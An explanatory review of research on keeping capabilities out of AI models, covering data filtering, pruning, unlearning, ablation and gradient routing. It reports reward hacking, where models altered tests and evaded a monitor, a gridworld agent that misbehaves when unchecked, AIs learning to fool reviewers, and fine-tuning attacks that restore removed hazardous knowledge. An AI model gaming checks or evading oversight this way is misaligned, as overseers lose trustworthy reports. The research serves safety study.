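Training only on the wanted task works for chess engines, but developers rarely make specialised language models this way. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out that the best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking, and that most specialised models are general ones with extra fine-tuning. They wanted to know whether broad data is merely convenient or sometimes necessary for a network to learn a narrow skill.

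One experiment uses an invented task about parity, which is whether a count is odd or even. The network's input is a string of 68 ones and zeros. The first four digits are switches, and each switch goes with a fixed set of four digits among the other 64, which the network isn't given. When one switch is on, the network has to output whether its four digits contain an odd or even number of ones. When all four switches are on, it has to do the same for all 16 digits together.

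The narrow skill was solving the combined problem. Forty networks were trained only on that problem, and none had learned it after two billion examples. Of forty networks trained on the four single-switch problems as well, 27 learned the combined one, usually within 200 million examples, though it made up only a fifth of their training.

Parity is hard to learn because even a network that has found 15 of the 16 right digits does no better than chance, so training has almost no gradient to follow. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network trained on the single-switch problems can find each group of four separately, and the combined answer is then the parity of four answers it can already compute.

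Networks with two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) learned the combined problem faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often. This fits the explanation, since the first layer can work out the four small answers and the second can combine them. But the easier problems also helped networks with a single hidden layer, so they must have some further benefit that Michaud and colleagues do not explain.

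The experiment gives some support to people who doubt that developers can build strong narrow systems, because narrow training failed where broader training succeeded. But the broader training added only the problems that made up the hard one. By the same logic, an AI engineer might need practice at arithmetic and geometry before it could design a bridge, but not at flattery. Developers would have a problem only if the unwanted skill were part of the wanted one, as modeling what clients believe may be part of running an engineering project. Michaud and colleagues also call their task fairly contrived, and note that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

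### Cutting a broad network down

If a skill needs broad training, a developer could train a broad network and then keep only the part that the skill uses. Michaud and colleagues tried this on small networks that had learned two separate families of parity problems. They switched off each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, and measured how much the error changed on the family they wanted to keep. They then deleted the neurons that changed the error least, a technique called pruning, and briefly retrained the rest.

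Often this didn't separate the two skills. Even when the researchers had deleted as many neurons as the wanted skill could bear, a little retraining brought back some of the unwanted one. The outcome varied from network to network, depending on the random numbers each had started with. It improved when they first trained the network further on the wanted family with a penalty added to the error:

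total error = error on the wanted problems + λ Σ √(Σ *w*²).

The inner sum runs over the weights *w* of one neuron, the outer sum runs over all the neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root measures a neuron's overall size. Shrinking a neuron from 0.1 to 0 lowers the penalty as much as shrinking one from 5 to 4.9, so neurons that do little for the wanted problems shrink to zero. After this treatment, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill however many neurons they kept.

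They then compared pruning with distillation on more natural tasks. In distillation, a small new network learns to match the output probabilities of a large one. The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 per cent accuracy. Pruning a network that could recognise all ten digits took fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and produced smaller networks. The second task was predicting Python code, starting from a Llama model with a billion weights. Pruning followed by retraining again needed less data than the alternatives to reach a given accuracy at a given size.

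Deleting random parts of the Llama model worked about as well, after some retraining, as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python. Llama doesn't seem to have separate sets of neurons for Python and everything else, or at least this method couldn't find them. The pruned digit and Python models are efficient specialists, but Michaud and colleagues did not test what they could still do outside their tasks, so it isn't known how well bounded they are.

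The paper ends with the question of where a model's generality comes from, on which Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree. If it comes from many separate mechanisms for separate tasks, developers should in principle be able to move the useful ones into a small network. If it comes from a single algorithm, a narrow system as strong as a general one may be much harder to make.

### Leaving medicine out

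A language model has to learn from a great deal of text before it can do anything useful, so developers can't train one on a single subject from the start. But they can leave a subject out by filtering the training data. Most leading AI companies already do some filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). To test how well it works, Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects because models this small know too little about weapons for the effect of filtering to be measurable.

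The usual method removes whole documents from the training data. This wastes good text, since an article about growing vegetables in water may mention salmonella only once. It also misses medical sentences in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford built a small classifier that classifies each token in context, so it can distinguish a virus in a patient from a computer virus. In the milder version of their method, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model did not learn to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

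For the largest model, the stronger version caused a 7,000-fold "slowdown" in medicine. If training this model took 7,000 hours on some computer, a smaller model trained on unfiltered text could have become equally good at predicting medical articles in one hour on the same computer. Removing whole documents caused a slowdown of only about 30-fold, so the equivalent unfiltered model would have taken about 233 hours.

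The slowdown can also be roughly expressed as a difference in model size. In a series like this one, the amount of training text grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the computation needed grows with the square of the model's size. The square root of 7,000 is about 84, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 1.8 billion/84, or about 21 million, weights. With document filtering, the equivalent would be about 330 million. Since 21 million is well below the smallest model in the series, the figure of 7,000 seems to come from extending a trend line past the measurements, and its exact value is uncertain. The advantage over document filtering is much too large for this uncertainty to matter. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

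In multiple-choice tests, the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Their scores in the humanities and in sciences outside biology and medicine did not drop noticeably, though their biology scores dropped slightly under token filtering. In response to common health questions, one filtered model wrote that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria".

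Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately from the 7,000-fold slowdown, by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical articles until they caught up with an unfiltered one. The largest model with the stronger token filtering needed 13 times as much text as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove what a model knows. So filtering increases the training needed to teach a model medicine, but by much less than the 7,000-fold figure suggests. Larger filtered models also needed a smaller share of their original training compute to catch up.

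The model with the stronger token filtering learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. Rathi and Radford think it could recognise medical questions without knowing medicine because it only had to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. In line with this, filtered models had more trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. A developer could not easily train such a model to refuse questions about one and attempt questions about the other.

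### Leaving out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens and filtered out text related to biological weapons. They flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. In the strictest version, this removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a classifier then restored some harmless documents that had been flagged in a later stage. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

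The researchers first had to fix their multiple-choice test, because a program that always picked the longest of the four options would have scored 46 per cent. They dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their general knowledge.

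The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about it, over some 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some of those safeguards stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which did not teach the filtered models the missing subject.

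The attack used about one eighteen-hundredth as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two powerful chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more. They expect the text to be harder to get. The test questions and accompanying documents had cost their makers more than $200,000, and putting together a collection of truly dangerous material might take rare expertise. Whether a filtered model stays bounded therefore depends on an attacker's access to experts as well as to computers.

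Filtering hardly helps against someone who already has the right document. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they put the relevant summary in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about science. The researchers remark that someone who can find the paper could also read it without the AI. That is fair for a single fact, but a model that can search the web and combine findings from fifty papers may save its user months of study. Adding a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text blocked this use of the summaries, but no defence they tested withstood the summaries and fine-tuning together.

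They also tried training models on false information about the subject, hoping this would protect better than filtering alone. It didn't work, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false text, which was full of biological vocabulary, made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit hints in the questions.

### Skills that have no vocabulary

Medicine and virology are relatively easy to filter out of training data because they have their own vocabulary, and much of what a doctor knows consists of facts that appear in a small part of all writing. The abilities to plan and to understand people are harder to filter out because many kinds of writing teach them, and no list of suspicious terms would identify those texts. Recipes and travel itineraries are plans, and generals' memoirs describe them. To follow a newspaper report of a strike, a reader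 has to understand what the union wants, what the company fears and what each believes about the other.

The classifiers would also select text by its topic rather than by what it teaches a model. Rathi and Radford point out that theirs finds text about medicine, which isn't the same as text that makes a model better at medicine. The two mostly coincide for medicine but not for planning, since a chess column may teach a model to look ahead without mentioning planning. Even in medicine, the filter became much less effective when the researchers deliberately introduced small numbers of errors into its classifications. They could compensate by removing more text, in some experiments up to half of all tokens, but the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

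Filtering has a poor record on behaviour too. Models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on scientific facts because they are precise and come from few documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks the facts. In their account, insulting someone takes no precise knowledge, and a model can put an insult together from words it learned elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

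Filtering training data would probably limit a model's ability to manipulate people without eliminating it. If developers left out sales manuals, studies of propaganda and the confessions of con artists, the model would probably know fewer techniques and fewer cases in which they worked. But it would still have been trained on thousands of novels in which characters lie to each other and the author explains why. To remove those as well, developers would have to remove most of the text that teaches a model to understand ordinary requests.

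Models trained on old text show how uneven a filter's effect can be. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. There were no digital computers then, so this cutoff in effect filtered out all programming. They gave models of this kind a few example Python programs and let them try each problem in a programming test a hundred times. The only correct answers were one-line programs, such as one that adds two numbers, and small changes to the examples. In one case, a model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

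Models trained on the modern web do much better, although the old-text models improved slowly as they grew. On basic tests of language and arithmetic, the 13-billion-weight model did about as well as a model of the same design trained on modern text. The 1930 cutoff kept computers out of its training text, but people had already written at length about making plans and deceiving each other.

Even a filter based on dates lets some later text through. An earlier version of the model could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later text can get in when an old book has a new introduction or a library record gives the wrong year. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) looks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025, testing whether a model can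 recall them and how well it predicts their descriptions. Prediction becomes harder around each model's cutoff date, as it should. But a correct answer about an earlier event doesn't prove the filter worked, since the model may have learned about the event from a modern account that the filter missed.

### Working out what the filter removed

A model may also learn something from fragments of text. In 2019, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages, some of which contained short passages of French, such as a quoted phrase in an English sentence. With suitable prompts, the model could use some basic French. This is one reason Rathi and Radford filter tokens instead of documents. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that any filter misses, in which case filtering would stop becoming more effective as models grow.

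A harder problem would arise if a model could work out a fact that appears nowhere in its training text. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by giving real cities invented names. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance between "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Distances from three known cities are usually enough to locate another, but no training example gave the city's real name. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country, and say what people eat there, without writing out any reasoning.

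In similar experiments, models trained on the results of individual coin flips learned that a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers learned to write down the function that connected them. They did worse when the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and didn't allow written reasoning. So the models probably combined the evidence during training, rather than recalling examples and working out the answer when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave both, but the ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated facts.

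*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests inference in the other direction, from an example to its explanation. The researchers trained models on descriptions of made-up chatbots but not on any conversations with them. GPT-4o could then name a chatbot from examples of the answers it would give, at least for one of the behaviours, but the smaller GPT-4o mini could not.

Inferences of this kind can also be wrong. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue that correct and false conclusions come from the same mechanism, which associates concepts whether or not they are related. Suppose a model learns that several people who live in Lyon speak French and also like chess. Told that Marie lives in Lyon, it may reasonably conclude that she speaks French, but it may also conclude without good reason that she likes chess. A model that uses such inferences to fill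 the gaps left by a filter may be confidently wrong about some of them, and a user without expertise would have trouble telling which.

These experiments differ from the case that worries developers. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 5,000 statements about each hidden city in one short training run, whereas hints about a filtered subject would be scattered among billions of other documents. The model also knew Paris well already and only had to connect it to a new name. Working out a whole science from hints would be much harder, as the filtered models' medical exam results suggest. But inferring a single conclusion from a few well-known facts is much more like the Paris puzzle, so a filter that removes only the conclusion gives little protection.

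### Systems that do not model people

Filtering can hardly keep knowledge of people out of a model trained on human writing, so some researchers have considered building powerful systems that don't model people. Yudkowsky described one such design, the *behaviorist genie*, on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment. This AI carries out tasks and understands objects and technology, but it may represent minds only with a few simple, approved models. The name refers to behaviorist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

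An AI restricted in this way would find it hard to manipulate its users. It also would not create models of people detailed enough to be conscious, a possibility Yudkowsky takes seriously. It might still do important work with materials and machines. But he thought it would need most of the other safety measures any task-performing AI needs, and that it couldn't learn what people value by studying them.

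The restriction would be hard to enforce. Human monitors might approve each new subject before the AI could model it, but they would be overwhelmed if it proposed one every second. A trained network doesn't propose subjects at all, and nobody labels which of its mechanisms deal with people. Some of them, like the ones Llama uses to track characters' beliefs, may not be specific to people. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists as unsolved the general problem of building an AI that never learns some particular thing, whatever else it learns.

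*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI, makes a fuller case for avoiding models of people. They imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People check the design before they build it. A design that looks good to them probably is good if the AI has no information about them. But an AI with a model of what they approve of may have found a design that merely looks good.

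Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If the AI has learned what impresses reviewers, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad designs, the probability falls to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 per cent. The review is then nearly worthless, since 50 per cent of the designs were good without it. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies old exams instead of the subject. They admit that some of the problem remains even if the AI has no model of people, because developers who keep fixing an AI until its designs pass review may select for designs that fool the reviewers. But they expect this pressure to be weaker.

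Their other main argument concerns programming mistakes. If an error reversed the sign of an AI's goal, an AI that solved abstract puzzles would solve them badly, while one that knew in detail what people want might pursue the opposite. They also write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Even if a helpful system would not suddenly start to manipulate people, someone inspecting the network might struggle to tell whether its thoughts about people served to help them or to deceive them, though they could probably tell those thoughts from thoughts about physics.

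Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge drawbacks to building AI that doesn't model people. Written instructions always leave something out, so it is hard to tell such an AI what one wants. Some information about people also gets in through the tasks themselves. The transit system is for passengers, so even describing that task involves people, and puzzles contain some information about whoever made them. For some tasks, imitating human thinking may be the best way to do well. Even if an AI could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, its owners would still have to work out how to use it for a better future. Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their arguments as decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether a system will model people, because it should do so either very well or not at all.

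One proposal is to train AI in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. AlphaFold 2 shows that a system can do valuable science without learning from human conversation, although its builders had a precisely defined problem and a large collection of known protein structures. General scientific reasoning would be harder to learn without human writing, which contains so many worked examples of it.

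Human supervision also makes it harder to keep an AI from learning about people. Developers can train an AI on results alone, for example by checking whether a simulated bridge stands, and the AI learns little about the people in charge. But many safety researchers also want people to judge how the AI reached its results, so that it doesn't learn to get them by dangerous means. Each judgement contains information about the person who made it, and an AI trained on enough of them will begin to learn what its supervisors notice and miss.

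## Isolating or removing a capability inside a trained network

If developers cannot keep a capability out of a model, they may still be able to delete it afterwards, provided that it sits in a part of the network that other capabilities don't use. Removing such a part, called a module, destroys one capability and spares the rest. Gradient training can work without forming modules, so researchers have to find out whether it forms them.

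### Switching parts off

The usual test is ablation, which means switching off part of a trained network and measuring what the network can no longer do. In a language model, the part is often an attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the one the model is working on. If *P*(*M*, *t*) is the performance of model *M* on task *t*, and *M*∖*S* is the model without the part *S*, the damage to the task is

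*P*(*M*, *t*) − *P*(*M*∖*S*, *t*).

Removing a module for mathematics would do heavy damage to mathematics and almost none to other tasks.

Zero ablation and mean ablation are two ways to switch off an attention head. Suppose a head's output is usually about 5 and varies between 4 and 6 depending on the text. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, which removes both the usual level and the variation, while mean ablation fixes it at 5, which removes only the variation. Zero ablation can do extra damage because the later layers have adapted to values near 5. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, still used zero ablation because the forms of mean ablation it tested often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

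An attention head may be doing a task even if switching it off has little effect. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network that could reach 98 per cent accuracy with only one head in a layer switched on. Switching off that head alone lowered accuracy by only 1 per cent, because other heads could do the same job.

A large effect from removing a component can also mislead, because a capability may depend on a component that doesn't contain it, just as a car needs its battery to start. Even if researchers have located a computation correctly, that may not be the best place to change it. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Peter Hase and colleagues, who used a tracing method to locate facts in a model's layers. The layers they identified were not the best ones to edit to change those facts.

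### Heads that one task depends on

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, found parts that come close to being modules. They studied mathematics, programming, swearing and rhyming in six models with between 1 and 14 billion weights. When they switched off five of the 784 attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by about 60 points, while its average on four general tests fell by 1 point. The separation was less sharp for some skills. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the five heads that mattered most for swearing lowered the model's score on that task by 80 points, but switching off the five for programming lowered its programming score by only 12.

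Finding these heads one at a time would be slow. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so picking the most damaging head, then the next, and so on up to five takes 5,120 tests. Bair and colleagues instead switched off random groups of heads, about a hundred times, and fitted the scores to the formula

score ≈ β₀ + Σ *x*ⱼ,

where β₀ is the score of the intact model, *x*ⱼ is the effect of switching off head *j*, and the sum runs over the heads that were off. They added a penalty that pushes most of the *x*ⱼ to zero. The method works if only a few heads matter and their effects roughly add up.

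Two heads accounted for most of the damage to mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier analysis of arithmetic in the same model had found that one of them mainly attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. That would explain why they matter so much, since a model can't add numbers it can't retrieve. Consistent with this, models did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept the heads for a task and switched off most of the others, so the heads were necessary for mathematics but not sufficient.

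Some attention heads mattered for nearly everything. Switching off a single head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in programming and 38 on the general tests. The model began repeating the same sentence, or gave the same program in answer to every request.

Hazardous knowledge was harder to locate than mathematics. Bair and colleagues used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads for the three subjects overlapped, and no method they tried lowered the score much. In two smaller Llama models, switching off one head reduced scores to the level of guessing on both WMDP and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge in the same format. The head seems to have been used for answering multiple-choice questions about facts, so a developer who looked only at the WMDP score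 would have wrongly concluded that the hazardous knowledge was gone.

### A part that two tasks share

Switching off heads can also make a model better at a task. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with about 3 billion weights each on arithmetic, programming and two language tests. For each model and task, they ranked the heads by how much switching each one off helped, took the top ten, and tried every combination of up to three. On new questions, the best combination raised accuracy in all twelve cases, usually by between 1 and 5 points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3's arithmetic, which rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent without any further training.

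Tests of whether a capability is bounded should include removing parts of the model (ablation) as well as prompting and retraining it, because ablation takes few resources and might strengthen an unwanted skill.

It may seem odd that successful training would leave parts in a network that make it worse at something. Nguyen and colleagues show how this can happen in a small model with three heads and three inputs, *U*, *V* and *W*, each of which is 1 or −1 at random. In task A, the model sees *U* and *V*, and the right answer is *bV*, so it should ignore *U*. In task B, it sees *U* and *W*, and the right answer is *aU* + *cW*. The model isn't told which task it is doing. It predicts *w*₀*U* + *w*₁*V* + *w*₂*W*, and its average squared errors are

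task A: *w*₀² + (*w*₁ − *b*)²

task B: (*w*₀ − *a*)² + (*w*₂ − *c*)².

Training can set *w*₁ to *b* and *w*₂ to *c*, which removes the second part of each error. But the tasks need different values of *w*₀. If *a* = 2, task A needs it to be 0 and task B needs it to be 2. The total error, *w*₀² + (*w*₀ − 2)², is smallest when *w*₀ = 1, so training arrives at that value and each task is left with an error of 1.

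Any head could carry any input, or several heads could share one. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient training from very small random weights almost always concentrates each input in a single head, and that each head is equally likely to be that head. The head that carries *U* has a 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, probability of carrying neither of the other inputs. In that case, removing it sets *w*₀ to 0 and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. The error on task A falls from 1 to 0, and the error on task B rises from 1 to 4. If the same head also carried *V*, removing it would leave an error of *b*² on task A, which is an improvement only if *b* is below 1.

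In the favourable case, the network is perfectly modular in one sense, because the input *U* has its own head. But that head isn't a module for either task, since both use it. A model's record of what its listener believes could be similar. Researchers might find it in one place and delete it cleanly, but the model would then be worse at both deceiving people and explaining things to them. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that conflicts of this kind explain the gains in their real language models.

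### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning tries to remove a capability without needing to find a module for it. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by raising the model's error on text about the subject it should forget. A widely used alternative, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on such text towards a random pattern and penalises changes in its activity on other text.

A model that fails a test after this treatment may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by whether the weights would be predictably different if the fact had been different. For example, if a model has lost the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, its weights should not be predictably different from what they would have been if the founding year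 were 1949.

One test of unlearning uses facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. Researchers made models unlearn all the facts, retrained the models on four fifths of them, and asked about the rest. Since the retraining didn't teach the remaining facts, a model that answered correctly must still have had them in its weights. With 628 questions for retraining, the models recovered at least 88 per cent of their original accuracy on facts learned in pretraining, for every unlearning method that left other knowledge largely intact. For comparison, a model that had lost all the facts and guessed among four options would still "recover" about 42 per cent if it had originally scored 60 per cent. Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning were easier to remove, so experiments that first teach a model invented facts may make unlearning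 look more effective than it is.

Newer methods do better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about cyber attacks. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6 to 28.7 per cent, but retraining on the other questions brought it back to 54.6. The best combination of methods, which included their own, lowered accuracy to 25.9 per cent, and retraining raised it only to 31.6. This combination lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.1 to 64.7 per cent, while RMU lowered it to 52.8.

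Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by the directions in which a model's internal activity varies. A few directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes activity along these, and retraining on almost any related text changes it back. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses is about

1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

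where σ² is the amount of variation along a direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90 per cent of the change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2 per cent along another with a hundredth of the variation. The new method therefore ignores the main directions and makes its changes along the minor ones. Its success is good evidence that unlearning need not be superficial, though an attacker who has the missing facts could still teach them to the model again.

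A low score straight after unlearning is a poor guide to how well the unlearning will last. In the experiment on cyber attacks, the same combination without the new method reached a lower score at first, 20.2 per cent, but rebounded to 37.2 per cent. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the same pattern in three models, finding that the methods that looked best before retraining had the largest rebounds after it. But a rebound doesn't always mean that a model has recovered the forgotten knowledge. One method had damaged a model called Zephyr so badly that its general accuracy was 26 per cent, and retraining on the forgotten subject raised that accuracy to 55 per cent. Much of the rebound probably came from the model regaining the ability to answer questions at all.

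Sometimes rewording a question is enough to recover unlearned knowledge, without retraining the model. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on invented facts. Reworded questions drew out the answers between 73 and 84 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent for a model that had unlearned nothing. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to badly damage much else in the model. Most unlearned models would therefore fail the definition of a bounded capability at a very small budget.

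### Deciding in advance where a capability goes

Unlearning might work better if developers knew which weights held the capability. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, avoid having to search for them by choosing the place before training starts. Gradient routing adds a factor, *m*, to the ordinary rule for adjusting a weight:

*w* ← *w* − η · *m* · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where η is the step size, as before, and *m* depends on both the weight and the text. To isolate biology, for example, developers reserve some weights for it. On text labelled as biology, *m* is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the rest, so only the reserved weights learn. After training, the developers delete them.

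Cloud and colleagues tried a version of this on a model with 0.7 billion weights, using a list of just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved part damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text as badly as its predictions of virology text, so they repaired it with a little training on ordinary text. They then retrained it on two virology documents to see how much of the capability would return. The model ended up worse at predicting virology text than before the deletion, but it kept much of the capability. Its average error was 0.18 higher on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, which means it typically gave the right token about 17 per cent less probability in virology and about 3 per cent less elsewhere.

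Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the procedure and tested it on a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology trained only this reserved part. For a sample of articles clearly about other subjects, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.

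After deleting the reserved part, they retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 350 steps, the same as for a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology by RMU took only 50. The 350 steps used about 92 million tokens of biology, roughly two thirds of the amount in the original training. Including the other text in the mixture, the retraining used only about 5 per cent as much text as the original training, so relearning biology still took much less training than starting again.

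The model did slightly worse on other subjects, performing about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computing power. Shilov and colleagues expect that, like a filtered model, it could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

Gradient routing has an advantage over filtering when labels are incomplete. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, they also respond to unlabelled text about it, and training then mostly adjusts them instead of the rest of the network. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured it in small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove the Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the network that remained after they deleted the reserved weights had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would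 from about 1 million tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights in larger models, though the largest model had only 64 million weights.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its network has a shared core and four small modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could switch on any combination of modules for a given customer, so one training run produces 16 different models, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. In models with 800 million weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering, and the removal withstood a short round of fine-tuning much better than unlearning did.

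When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training text, their model without its modules predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60 per cent of its training. With filtering, the model did as well as an ordinary one that had completed 85 per cent. Much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, so the 60 per cent result is better than it may sound. In tests with full labels, the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether post-training would blur the separation.

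### Removing a habit of cheating

These experiments all concern knowledge, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers did not intend. They gave Qwen3-8B puzzles in which it had to combine some numbers to reach a target. The model returned a solution and a program for testing it, and got full reward if the solution passed, so it could cheat by changing the test. An automatic monitor caught the model when it replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed the other ways of cheating.

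When the model was penalised for the cheating that the monitor caught, it learned to cheat differently. It stopped replacing the test, but in about 26 per cent of attempts it removed the rule that each number may be used only once. Ward and colleagues instead left the reward unchanged and added two sets of new weights to the model. Attempts that the monitor flagged trained only the first set, and the others trained both. By the end of training, the full model cheated often, but it almost never did after the researchers deleted the first set. Without that set, it also solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training, on a version where cheating was impossible.

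In a second experiment, Ward and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B to imitate records of AI agents working on programming tasks. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They then deleted the weights reserved for cheating and told the model to cheat. It cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on the honest records cheated on about 30 per cent. The result comes from a single run, and they present it as evidence about the model's tendencies. They did not report trying to retrain the model to cheat, so the result does not show that it had lost the ability.

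The method often leaves a model worse at the intended task than a penalty would, perhaps because some of the useful learning ends up in the weights that developers delete. If the full model comes to cheat every time, there are no honest attempts left to reinforce. Ward and colleagues had to do part of the training with the cheating weights switched off, because otherwise performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of six simple test environments.

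### Planning and reasoning about people

None of the gradient-routing studies tried to isolate planning or the ability to model people. An early experiment by Cloud and colleagues comes closest. A simulated agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and could end at a diamond, which the researchers wanted, or at a ghost. The researchers could check where it ended only some of the time, and the agent could tell in advance when they could. Ordinary training with rewards and penalties produced an agent that avoided ghosts when the researchers could check and went to nearby ones when they could not. With gradient routing, the agent had one subnetwork for each destination, and using only the diamond subnetwork worked better than the alternatives even when the researchers could rarely check. But each subnetwork received the whole grid and presumably learned to find its way across it, so removing one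 took away a destination but left the agent able to navigate.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three types of attention head that a model uses to infer an abstract rule from examples, such as that the third item repeats the first. As the researchers ablated (switched off) more of these heads, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. In a comparison condition, they had to switch off almost every head to get the same result. A form of reasoning can therefore depend on a small part of a network. But inferring rules from examples is useful in almost every subject, so few developers would want to delete it.

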